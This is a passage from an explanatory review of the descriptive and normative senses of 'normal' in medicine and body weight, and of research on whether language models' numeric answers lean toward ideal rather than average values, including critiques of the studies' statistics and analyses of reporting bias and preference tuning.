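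The choice of people used to set an interval can also mislead. Timbrell notes that Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than other groups, but that the intervals come mainly from white populations. A Black patient's level can therefore fall inside the interval and still be low for that patient, and Timbrell thinks doctors have probably missed deficiencies as a result.

A **clinical decision limit** is a cut-off that researchers or expert panels base on the risk of a particular harm, regardless of how many people fall beyond it. Gounden and Moodley (2025), in *What's in a number*, use diabetes as their example. The 1979 American criteria relied on three fairly small studies that measured how people's bodies handled glucose and followed them for three to eight years to see who developed retinopathy, a disease of the retina. In 1997 an expert panel lowered the limit for fasting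 glucose from 7.8 to 7.0 millimoles per litre. Without any change in people's glucose levels, someone with a reading of 7.4 now met the criterion for diabetes.

Decision limits depend on more than risk. The same panel kept the existing limit for a second glucose test because many large studies had already used it. Authorities also disagree about where normal fasting glucose ends. The American Diabetes Association puts the boundary at 5.6 and the World Health Organization (WHO) at 6.1, so a reading of 5.8 is normal only by the WHO's definition.

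"Is her haemoglobin normal?" can have both a correct yes and a correct no, depending on whether "normal" means within the range for healthy children or high enough not to count as anaemic. WHO counts children aged 6 to 59 months as anaemic if they have less than 110 grams of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per litre of blood. *Reference intervals for hemoglobin and mean corpuscular volume*, a study of Canadian children aged 2 to 36 months, found a reference interval that extended below 110. A toddler with a reading in the part of that interval below 110 is within the range for healthy children but anaemic by WHO's definition. An earlier study of Canadian children aged three to five found an interval of 113.5 to 143.1, so a four-year-old with a reading of 112 would be below the range for healthy children but not anaemic.

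### Normal weight

Official usage of "normal" for body weight is normative, even at a statistics office. Eurostat's *Normal weight* (2021) defines normal weight as a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 18.5 and less than 25.

Most Americans are above this range. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mean BMI of 29.4 for men and 30.0 for women, with medians of 28.2 and 28.3, from measurements taken in 2021–2023. "Normal weight", which ends at a BMI of 24.9, covers only about the leanest quarter of American men. The average man was 68.9 inches tall and weighed 199 pounds. The normal range for that height ends at about 169 pounds, so two reasonable answers to "What does a normal man of this height weigh?" differ by 30 pounds. "Normal height" is less ambiguous, because doctors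 don't recommend a height to adults.

The two senses of "normal" weight used to agree better. Fryar, Afful and Saif (2026) report in *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* that in 1960–1962, 31.5% of Americans aged 20 to 74 were overweight but not obese, and 13.4% were obese. Just over half had a BMI below 25, so the median adult was also of normal weight by the official definition. In 2021–2023, only 28% had a BMI below 25. The overweight share had hardly changed, at 31.3%, but 40.8% were obese.

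Research suggests that health risks may begin at a lower BMI among Asian people than among other groups, so the health-based range doesn't suit everyone equally well. A phrase such as "for an Asian woman" may therefore change the right answer in both the normative and the descriptive sense.

### Normal growth

WHO's charts for children under five are openly normative. According to WHO's *Child growth standards* (2025), a United Nations review in 1993 called for charts showing how children should grow, to replace one showing how children in a single country had grown. Researchers then recruited 8,440 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. The children lived in places where there was little to limit their growth, such as poor diet or infection, and their mothers followed health advice such as breastfeeding and not smoking.

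The growth charts of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) are a descriptive reference. They show how American children grew between 1963 and 1994, but CDC's *Comparing Growth Chart Methodologies* warns that they don't imply this growth was healthy. Only a third of the children under two in the CDC data were breastfeeding at three months, whereas all the children in the corresponding World Health Organization (WHO) data were still breastfeeding at twelve months. CDC excluded only babies with a very low birth weight, while the WHO researchers also excluded, among others, twins, poor children and those whose mothers smoked.

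The choice of growth chart affects diagnoses. When WHO replaced the older international reference with its own growth standards, more children counted as stunted, meaning short for their age. More babies under six months counted as underweight, but fewer older children did.

WHO's standards are still percentiles from real children, calculated with much the same statistical method that CDC used. They are normative because of how WHO chose the children, as with a reference interval, except that WHO also selected for how families lived. These standards cover only children under five, and WHO's charts for ages 5 to 19 are a reference that reuses American data from 1977. When a child turns five, a parent who follows the WHO charts switches from a chart of how children should grow to one of how some American children once grew, so "normal for her age" changes from a normative sense to a descriptive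 one.

### What people want when they ask

A doctor can look up which sense of "normal" a growth chart uses, but much less is known about which sense people mean when they ask a chatbot or a search engine whether something is normal. No published study appears to have sorted real queries by the sense the user intended. "Is it normal to…" is plausibly often a request for reassurance, but the only support for this is intuition and scattered examples.

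One such example is the essay *Is That Normal?*, from a newsletter on Montessori education. Its author first tells parents that the behaviour is common, then considers whether it is healthy, reasoning that the first answer tends to end the discussion. If "normal" means average and most children are anxious, an anxious child needs no explanation, whereas a departure from health has a cause that someone might find. This is an adviser's opinion of what parents need to hear, and some parents may have wanted only the first answer.

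*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analyses health questions that people have asked chatbots. Its categories include requests to explain a test result, compare treatments and learn what causes a disease. "Is a resting heart rate of 55 normal?" could fall into the test-result category both when the user wants to know how common that rate is and when they want to know if they should see a doctor. But the paper also categorises what users write after the first reply, including requests for clarification and disagreement with the advice. These later messages may be the best available evidence of what users meant. A user who learns that a symptom is common and replies "Yes, but is it dangerous?" was probably asking about health from the start.

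## How far language models' answers lean toward the ideal

Sivaprasad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether language models lean towards the ideal, which they measure with a statistic they devised, α̂. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, they tested GPT-4 on everyday quantities such as hours of television. The version published in July 2025 covers 500 quantities and 15 models. Both versions include an experiment with an invented hobby, which shows a real but modest lean. The results for everyday quantities are much less convincing, and the researchers don't ask a model for a "normal" amount in either version.

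### Average, ideal and the first number that comes to mind

In the 2024 version, the researchers asked GPT-4 three questions about each of 40 quantities, in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the next. For television, they asked for the average number of hours "a person watches in a day" and for the ideal number "for a person to watch in a day". In the third prompt, they told the model to "enter the first number that comes to mind" and to be spontaneous, because there was no correct answer. They call this reply the sample. They adapted the third prompt from a 2020 study in which Bear, Knobe and three colleagues had asked people about the same 40 quantities.

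The paper works through television as an example. At temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose its most probable next word or word fragment, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5:

α̂ = (3.5 − 2.5) / (3.5 − 2) = 0.67

That value of 0.67 is a little higher than the 0.58 from Bear and Knobe's survey. But the appendix to the same version lists the temperature-zero sample as 3.5 hours, which makes α̂ zero. At the higher temperature used for the main results, the means over ten runs were 3.36 for the average, 1.85 for the ideal and 3.25 for the sample, so α̂ is 0.07. The text gives 0.92 for this case, which is what the formula produces if the average and the ideal are swapped. GPT-4's lean on television was therefore close to zero in both of the paper's tables, and the 0.67 depends on a single number that one of them contradicts.

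Any lean toward the ideal could also partly reflect the wording of the third prompt, which asked for the number of hours of TV "for a person to watch". This phrase sounds like a recommendation, and it was used in the question about the ideal, while the question about the average had "a person watches".

### What a constant answer would score

In the main result of the 2024 version, the sample was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 quantities. Sivaprasad and colleagues had dropped four others because GPT-4 didn't answer consistently for them. If each sample were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of 24 or more on the ideal side would be 0.033.

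The samples themselves look very odd:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Sample | On the ideal side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories per day | 2400 | 2000 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 | Yes |
| Minutes on social media per day | 144.1 | 30 | 3.05 | Yes |
| Times a person swears per day | 80 | 0 | 2.97 | Yes |
| Hours of sleep per night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | No |
| Computer crashes per week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.8 | No |

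GPT-4's figure of 3.7 calories a day is not a plausible ideal. Across the different quantities, 25 of the 36 samples were between 2 and 4. In the appendix's list of all 40 quantities at temperature zero, every sample is between 2 and 4, and 30 are exactly 3. GPT-4 seems to have followed the instruction literally and produced the first number that came up, with little influence from the question that followed.

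Such answers can still appear to lean towards the ideal. The model's ideal was zero for 19 of the 36 quantities, including lies, parking tickets and smoking, so any number below the average for these counts as a move towards the ideal. Most of the averages were well above 3. A program that ignored the question and always printed 3.3 would fall on the ideal side of the average for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4 did. The paper's test would give the program a p-value of 0.006, which is more significant than GPT-4's result.

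Quantities whose ideal is above the average are a better check, because a low stock answer moves away from the ideal. Of the six such quantities in the table, GPT-4's sample moved towards the ideal for only two, coffee and laundry. In the 2020 study, people's answers moved towards the ideal for six of the seven quantities whose ideal was higher, and for 29 of all 40. Their numbers were also sensible, such as 1,859 calories a day.

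Models' apparent lean towards the ideal may have more to do with how they produce numbers than with values. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin tested models as a source of random draws in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* and concluded that they perform below expectations. A model that keeps returning to the same few numbers will seem to lean towards the ideal on some lists of questions and away from it on others.

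### The 500 quantities of 2025

The 2025 study repeats the comparison on a larger scale, with quantities from areas such as education, health, personal finance and the environment. In an April 2025 draft, Sivaprasad and colleagues report that samples fell on the ideal side for 304 of 444 quantities (68%), compared with 67% in the 2024 version.

The new version partly removes the problem of the constant answer. Its example prompt no longer includes a request for the first number that comes to mind, only for the number of hours of TV "a person watches in a day". This wording gives the model less reason to pick a stock number and doesn't hint at a recommendation. The list of quantities also includes many good habits. Of the 26 about the environment, 19 are things most people would like to see more of, such as planting trees and composting. For these, a low stock answer would usually count against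 the theory.

However, the draft doesn't give the average, ideal and sample for each of the 500 quantities, so readers can't repeat the check that discredited the earlier table. Its appendix still includes that old temperature-zero table, in which a person consumes 4 calories a day, as further support. The draft could have ruled out a general preference for small numbers just by reporting separate counts for quantities with high and low ideals.

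Some of the new quantities are also poor tests of what a model does when the sense is unspecified, because their wording specifies it. The appendix's full list of concepts has only about 280 entries, and 18 of them already contain the word "average", as in the average lifespan of a smartphone before its owner replaces it. Unless the researchers reworded these, they explicitly asked for the average in the sample prompt. Another entry is the amount of emergency savings "recommended for a person", which is a norm.

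The 68% is therefore suggestive at best, and like Bear and Knobe's count for people, it ignores how far each answer moved.

### Glubbing

The experiment with an invented hobby is much less exposed to these problems. Sivaprasad and colleagues described a hobby called "glubbing" to the model and gave it the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D−. In one condition, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible and high numbers got the best grades. In another, doctors warned that long hours were dangerous and low numbers got the best grades. A neutral condition gave no advice, and in the prompt printed in the appendix, the best grades went to numbers near the middle. The researchers then asked the model for either the average number of glubbing hours or the first number that came to mind.

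GPT-4 gave averages close to 45 whether high or low numbers had the good grades. Its samples had a mean of 46.7 when high numbers were good and 36.5 when low numbers were good. In the neutral condition, its samples didn't differ significantly from the averages it gave.

A stock answer can't explain this result, because a model that always said 40 would show no difference between the condition where low numbers were good and the one where high numbers were good. As in Bear and Knobe's experiment with an invented tool, the researchers set both the average and the ideal. When they assigned the grades at random, the samples no longer shifted. The effect also appeared with a two-peaked distribution centred on 35 and 65, and with ten other made-up names, including "snorpixing" and "quimplishing".

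The effect is small, however, especially in the upward direction. "The more the better" doesn't specify an ideal number, but the best-graded values in the printed lists can serve as ideals, which gives 82 hours where high numbers are good and 0 where low numbers are good. With an average of 45, α̂ is about 0.05 upwards and 0.19 downwards. An optimizer would have answered 82 where high numbers are good, so Sivaprasad overstated the effect when she called language models "value optimizers" in a talk on this research.

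The lists may also explain part of the downward lean. The printed list for the condition in which low numbers are good has a mean of 42.1 hours, and the list for the opposite condition has a mean of 44.1 hours. If every run used these same lists, about two hours of the ten-hour difference between the conditions come from the lists rather than the grades.

The lean toward the ideal is uneven across the six models compared. The figures below, from the 2025 draft, are the mean sample minus the mean reported average, in hours. The last column is instead the difference between the mean samples in the two conditions.

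| Model | Low numbers good | High numbers good | Difference between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | −8.1 | +1.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3-70b | −9.6 | +1.5 | 11.3 |
| Mistral-7b | +0.9 | +9.0 | 7.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | +1.7 | +9.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −7.3 | +1.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4 | −8.8 | +1.7 | 10.6 |

The Llama and GPT models leaned strongly toward the ideal when low numbers were good and only slightly when high numbers were. The two models from Mistral did the opposite. When doctors warned against long hours, Mixtral's samples were a little above its average, and the draft marks this shift as significant although it is away from the ideal. The last column is the fairest measure of the effect of the grades and advice, because it cancels any general bias a model has toward high or low numbers. By that measure, all six models leaned toward the ideal by 7 to 11 hours.

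### Representative numbers and attempts at correction

The glubbing test asks for the first number that comes to mind, so that phrase might cause the lean toward the ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues therefore tried ten wordings in the 2025 draft. Some asked for a "representative" number, the closest the study comes to asking for a typical one, and others asked for a number that followed the distribution.

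GPT-4's mean sample was on the ideal side of its average with every wording, whether high or low numbers were good, but the size of this lean is much less well established than its direction. The difference between the two conditions ranged from 3.7 to 7.3 hours, less than in the main experiment, and two of those hours might again come from the lists. When low numbers were good, changing "a representative number" to "one representative number" raised the mean from 39.1 to 43.3. The original wording gave 40.3 here, compared with 36.5 in 2024.

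Two further prompts tried to correct it. The researchers took a wording that asked for a number illustrative of the distribution and added a sentence telling the model not to go higher than likely samples, or not to go lower. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), their web summary of the published paper, describes such corrections as leaving a residual pull. The draft's figures are less encouraging than that:

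| Condition | Gap without the correction | Gap with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| High numbers good | 2.3 hours above the average | 2.5 hours above |
| Low numbers good | 1.8 hours below the average | 4.3 hours below |

Neither correction reduced the gap, and the second may have widened it, perhaps by drawing attention to low numbers. The instruction was vague, since a model that treats 47 as a likely value can follow it without changing its answer. Asking for the mean worked much better, and GPT-4's reported averages stayed near 45 throughout. The lean appears when the request leaves the choice of number open, so a user who wants the average can largely avoid it by asking for the average.

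### Prototypes

In another experiment, which bears more closely on the word "typical", Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 48 descriptions of teachers, dogs, salads and so on from Bear and Knobe's third study, and combined its ratings into a prototypicality score in the same way. The score differed from the averageness rating in the direction of the ideal for 39 of 46 descriptions, leaving out two that were rated exactly as average as they were ideal.

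GPT-4's lean toward the ideal doesn't depend on the praise implied by "good example", which could otherwise explain it, as it could for people. The appendix to the 2024 version gives the ratings separately. On "prototypical example" alone, GPT-4's rating was on the ideal side of the averageness rating for 31 of the 46 descriptions, equal to it for 13 and on the side away from the ideal for 2.

In the separate ratings, people rated the superb members of each category as less prototypical than the ordinary ones, whereas GPT-4 rated the two about the same, with means of 5.44 for the superb members and 5.38 for the ordinary ones. GPT-4 gave the teacher who inspires every student 1 out of 7 for averageness and 6.5 for prototypicality, and gave the dull but competent teacher 4.5 on both. People seem to have taken "prototypical" to exclude the exceptional, but GPT-4 did so only for hospitals and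 vacations.

This may be the best evidence that a model reads a word close to "typical" in a more normative sense than people do. It comes from eight categories and one model, GPT-4, which is now old. Bear and Knobe published their descriptions in 2017, so GPT-4 may also have been trained on them, though that wouldn't obviously push its ratings towards the ideal.

### Recovery times

To show that the lean toward the ideal could do harm, Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of symptoms, such as fever, chills and headache, and asked how long patients would take to recover. They also asked for the average and the ideal recovery time. By their count, GPT-4's estimate of how long patients would take was on the ideal side of the average in 26 of 35 cases. They warn that a hospital relying on such estimates might discharge patients too early.

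The table in the 2025 draft supports a milder conclusion. It has 34 rows, two of them identical, and in 25 the sample falls on the same side of the average as the ideal. In 16 of those 25, the sample differs from the average by half a unit or less. A typical row has an average of 12.5 and an ideal and sample of 12. GPT-4 often gave averages that ended in a half, while its other answers were more often whole numbers, so some of the apparent lean could be due to rounding. In four of the 25, the model's ideal was longer than its average, so a lean toward the ideal would keep the patient in longer. The sample was shorter than the average in 21 of the 34 rows, the same in six and longer in seven.

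A few differences are big enough to matter. For painful urination with pelvic pain, the average was 4.5, while the sample and the ideal were both 2.5. For increased thirst, fatigue and blurred vision, however, the sample was 12, well above the average of 9.5 and the ideal of 4.

The doctor's task in this scenario also matters. The draft describes it as predicting recovery times, but *A Theory of LLM Sampling* describes it as recommending them. A prediction that leans toward the ideal is a mistake, whereas a recommendation is supposed to take account of what is good for the patient.

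### Larger models, tuned models and their ideals

According to *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, models lean further toward the ideal as they get larger and with instruction and preference tuning. The effect of size is hard to see in the glubbing figures. Llama-3-70b leaned more than Llama-2-7b, but it is from a later generation as well as ten times as large. Mixtral leaned slightly less than the smaller Mistral-7b. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) supports the claim about tuning, drawing the conclusion in its title from tests that include games and lotteries.

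The researchers also found that models' ideals often differ from people's. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal for 19 quantities, while people did so for only one, cheating on a partner. People put the ideal share of high-school students who drink underage at 13.71%, while GPT-4 put it at zero. People may have been thinking of what was achievable, or may be less bothered by teenagers drinking. A model with stricter ideals will give answers further from the average than people do, even when its α̂ is the same as theirs. For example, with an average of 36% and an α̂ of 0.5, an ideal of 13.71% gives an answer of about 25%, and an ideal of zero gives 18%.

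The paper also reports that the α̂ scores of GPT-4 and of people were uncorrelated across quantities, with a coefficient of −0.02. This is weak evidence about values. For car washes per year, GPT-4 gave an average of 12.02, an ideal of 12.00 and a sample of 3.34, which makes α̂ 434. If the researchers kept that score, it would outweigh all the others in the correlation. Most of the samples were also stock numbers.

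### Studies closer to "normal" and "typical"

No published study appears to have asked models for a "normal" or "typical" amount and compared the answers with the same models' estimates of the average and ideal amounts. Several recent studies are similar, but their questions leave out the ambiguous words "normal" and "typical".

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks about the two senses separately. It gives a model a story in which somebody could report wrongdoing and asks "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?", and then what the model itself would do. Adding "Is it normal to report?" would directly test which sense the model gives "normal", because that answer could be compared with its answers to the first two questions.

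Models distinguish the typical from the ideal when they answer such paired questions. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) examines how bystanders react when somebody breaks a social norm. Models tended to predict that people would gossip, but gave confronting the offender as the ideal response. Their predictions still exaggerated how often people intervene, and intervening is also what the models recommended. The models predict that behaviour falls short of the ideal but seem to underestimate the gap. A model's own average may therefore already lean towards the ideal, and α̂ would not capture that part of the lean.

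Simulated surveys show a similar error. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) gave three models the demographic details of American voters and had them answer questions from a 2020 election survey as those voters. All three chose socially desirable answers more often than the real respondents had. Real respondents also tend to make themselves look good in surveys, so the models' answers were probably even further from how people actually think and behave. But the task was to imitate a particular person, not to interpret a word such as "normal", so the result is evidence of a general lean towards approved answers.

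The nearest evidence on "typical" concerns what is characteristic of a kind, which need not be common or good. Laying eggs is characteristic of ducks, for example, even though males and ducklings don't do it. A feature can also be common without being characteristic. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had twelve models rate general statements of this sort. Psychologists class some of these statements, such as "Tigers are striped", as expressing a real connection between a kind and a property. All twelve models rated those statements as more characteristic than the rest. For properties that only a minority have, such as laying eggs, the difference held up in a further comparison for seven of the models. A model asked for a typical duck may therefore describe one that lays eggs, and that answer would be neither an average nor an ideal.

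## How training text and preference tuning change the default

Sivaprasad and colleagues report that models lean further towards the ideal after instruction and preference tuning. But the base model has already learned from text that poorly reflects how people live, so some of a model's mistakes about normal behaviour arise before tuning.

### What people write about

People seldom write down what everyone already knows. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them **reporting bias**. They looked up word counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as common as phrases for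 motorcycle crashes, although the United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and only 83 plane crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for this. Writers leave out what readers can work out, so they mention a pencil's color if it is blue but not if it is yellow. They also choose subjects that interest people, even when those subjects are rare. For example, *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes an earlier comparison of press coverage with death statistics, which found that newspapers gave too little coverage to every form of disease and too much to violence and catastrophes.

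The same bias affects numbers. For *How Large Are Lions?* (2019), researchers automatically collected measurements of objects from a very large body of web text. The resulting average temperatures for US states were exaggerated towards heat. The weight listed for alfalfa was in tons, presumably because people weigh the harvest and not the plant. The researchers still considered the collection fairly resistant to reporting bias because it was so big.

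A model that learned about drinking only from anecdotes would probably overestimate it, since few people write about an evening when they had one beer. But people also write a lot of advice about drinking, and the limits it recommends would push the estimate down. Reporting bias alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a base model's figure for a normal amount of drinking will be above or below the true average.

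Developers also change the mixture of text before training begins. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) by topic. Health made up 6.5% of it and social life 4.8%. FineWeb-Edu, a popular filter that keeps the pages that score highest for educational value, raised health to 14.3% and cut social life to 1.3%, so the ratio of health text to social life text rose from about 1.4 to 11.

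Wettig and colleagues didn't count advice separately, and a health page can report a survey rather than recommend a limit. Still, a base model trained on the filtered pages probably learns from more text about what is good for people and less about how they spend their evenings. If so, the choice of training text explains some of the lean towards the ideal.

### Whether larger models overcome reporting bias

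In the Google Books collection, "green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana". In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the small language model RoBERTa a sentence to complete about the colour of most bananas, and it ranked green first.

They then tested much larger models on 521 objects. The correct answers came from the dataset behind *The World of an Octopus* (2021), which was built by asking people about the colours, because word counts from Wikipedia would have had the same bias as the models. For objects with a single typical colour, choosing the colour that appears most often with the object's name in books was right 43.9% of the time. With five examples in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model was right 19.7% of the time and the largest 82.3%.

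Text contains indirect evidence of what is usual, which may be how the larger models learned the right colours. Gordon and Van Durme point out that somebody who writes "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out that larger models instead memorise longer passages in which somebody states the typical colour. They also asked about the colour of "most" bananas, which specifies the descriptive sense. Their result shows that a large model can give the usual colour when asked for it, but not how it would answer a vaguer question about a "normal" banana.

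Larger scale doesn't correct every form of reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from captioned pictures. Someone who posts a photograph from a match writes "at the game today!" and doesn't count the 37 people in it. The paper estimated that only 1.7% of the captions in LAION, a huge public collection, give a count that matches something visible in the picture. Larger models and more data did not make up for the missing information. Better instructions to caption writers helped, and some sets of instructions produced two to three times as many counts and positions as others.

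The difference from bananas may be that some people do write that bananas are yellow, whereas hardly anybody records how many people stood behind a field. Judging what is normal mostly means separating likely events from unlikely ones, which models do less well than separating possible events from impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives a related explanation for this gap. People hardly ever write about impossible events but often write about unlikely ones.

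*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test for the kind of quantity that people ask about. The researchers compared models' answers with ten sets of US statistics on subjects such as drinking, drug use, diabetes and income. They asked each question in two ways. In the first, they asked about a person, as in "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" with the real proportions. In the second, they asked the model directly for the probability that such a person had used marijuana. A score of 100 meant that the model's figures were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, and 0 meant that they were no better than a simple guess.

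On questions that divided the population by one characteristic, such as age, the best models scored an average of 22 when asked about a person and 41 when asked for the probability. A harder set of questions combined several characteristics. On that set, a program that gave the overall US rate for every group would have scored 46, and the researchers note that every model would score near zero if measured against this program. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and are no longer recent, so newer ones may well do better.

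Instruction tuning had little consistent effect on these scores, improving some models and making others worse. The base models already represented the population poorly, which makes it harder to argue that they start out accurate and tuning makes them inaccurate. Tuning might still change which of its possible answers a model gives, even if it leaves the model's statistical knowledge largely unchanged.

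### How preference tuning tilts the answers

In preference tuning, developers adjust a model so that its replies earn a higher reward, but they penalise it for moving too far from where it started. The standard method balances the two. In theory, it ends with these probabilities:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here x is a possible answer to a given request, π₀(x) is its probability before tuning, r(x) is its reward and π*(x) is its probability after tuning. β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model has often already been instruction-tuned, but a base model is the simplest example.

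The formula comes from maximizing reward minus penalty. The penalty grows with the logarithm of π(x)/π₀(x), the factor by which an answer has become more probable. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(x) − β·log(π(x)/π₀(x)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(x) gives the formula, with a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

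Suppose a base model, asked for a normal number of hours of TV a day, answers 2, 4 or 6 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose also that raters prefer lower answers, which gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and that β is 1.

| Answer | Before tuning | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.20 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 4 hours | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
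| 6 hours | 0.30 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The mean answer falls from 4.2 hours to about 3.25. If the ideal is 2 hours and the average is 4.2, α̂ for the mean answer is 0.43, although no single answer blends the two. The most probable answer changes from 4 hours to 2, so at temperature zero the model would give the ideal as its answer after only this moderate tilt.

A lighter penalty makes the tilt stronger. With β at 0.5, the mean falls to about 2.6 hours, and with β at 5 it falls only to 4.0. Tuning can't produce an answer that the starting model would never give, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

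Preference tuning shifts answers towards the ideal only if raters favour the ideal, because the rewards alone determine the direction of the shift. The rewards in this example are invented. If raters checked the statistics and gave a reward of 1 to the answer of 4 hours and 0 to the others, the share of answers at 4 hours would rise from 50% to 73%, while the mean would fall only from 4.2 to 4.1.

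Raters may also favour the ideal for some requests but not others. A rater has good reason to prefer the accurate figure in reply to "What is the average number of hours?", but may prefer the healthier number in reply to "What is a normal number of hours?" because it seems more helpful. Tuning would then change a model's default reading of "normal" without affecting its answers about the average. GPT-4's behaviour in the glubbing experiment fits this pattern, since its averages stayed near 45 while its free choices moved. But the experiment had no base model for comparison, so it can't show that tuning was responsible.

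### Predicting what people do in games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether tuning makes models worse at predicting real behaviour. They compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models, each pair from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In some games, people bargained over a sum of money or haggled over a price. In others, they decided whether to buy from a seller who might be lying about quality. The rest were games with two options for each player, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other.

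The researchers gave each model the rules and everything that had happened so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. In each pair, the better model was the one whose probabilities correlated more closely with what people did. The researchers kept 235 comparisons after dropping those in which either model put too much probability on words that weren't valid decisions, or in which neither predicted people even moderately well.

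| Task | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 |
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Two-option games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models did better than tuned models in 213 of the 235 comparisons. Prompt format doesn't explain this. Tuned models are designed for prompts laid out as a chat and base models for plain text, but base models won about five times as often as tuned ones when both got the same format, whether chat or plain text. The comparisons are not fully independent, because many of the models are closely related. The Qwen family alone accounts for 97 of the comparisons. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, so the result doesn't depend on one developer.

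The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. Tuned models predicted people's choices better in all 12 types of one-off game, which came from a set of 2,416 games with about 93,000 decisions. In the lotteries, people chose between gambles such as a 60% chance of $10 (and $2 otherwise) and an 80% chance of $7 (and $1 otherwise).

Tuned models also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. They won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in price negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Across the later rounds, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8.

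This reversal counts against the simplest explanation, that tuning damages a model's abilities in general, because the tuned models predict people better than their own base models do on one-off games and lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning changes which patterns of behaviour a model expresses. People who make a single choice often act roughly as theory recommends, so a model that leans towards the recommended choice predicts them well. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and such a model predicts this behaviour poorly.

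A narrower loss of ability could still explain the results. Longer games require a model to use a history of offers and replies, and tuning might make models worse at this. The first-round results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the first round has no history. Testing models on a task where people behave as they should even with a long history would help separate them.

"Normative" also covers two things in this study. The researchers describe tuning as favouring conduct that raters approve of, such as cooperation and fairness. But their direct measure of how normative the predictions were is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few raters would approve of. Tuned models' predictions for the one-off games correlated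 with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, and base models' at 0.28. People's own choices correlated with it at 0.62, so moving towards the equilibrium in these games also tended to bring predictions closer to what people chose. The correlations are good evidence that tuning moves predictions towards textbook answers, but weaker evidence that it moves them towards approved behaviour.

All of this is indirect evidence about how models interpret "normal" and "typical". None of the tests depended on how a model understood either word, and predicting whether a particular person will accept an offer is a different task from saying what a normal offer is. One version of the prompt asked models to predict what a human would do, which leaves little doubt that the descriptive sense is wanted, and base models still won 105 to 3 in the bargaining and negotiation games.

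Tuning seems to change how models expect people to behave as well as their default reading, at least in long games. If it had changed only the default reading, naming the descriptive sense should have removed most of the difference, but it didn't. A user who asks a tuned model for an average may therefore get an answer that uses the right sense but is still too flattering.

### A preference for familiar wording

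Raters can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to whether an answer is healthy or virtuous. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters prefer text that sounds familiar. The paper calls this preference **typicality bias** and measures a text's familiarity by the probability a base model assigns to it.

A test for this preference for familiar text used HelpSteer, a public collection of replies that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same request with the same correctness rating. A base model's probabilities helped predict which reply people found more helpful, which they shouldn't have done if only correctness mattered. The estimated weight on familiarity was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each ±0.07.

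Familiarity may not be the only reason raters favour probable text. Two equally correct replies can differ in how clear or complete they are, and a base model may also give clear text a higher probability. As long as raters do favour probable text, tuning has much the same effect whatever their reason.

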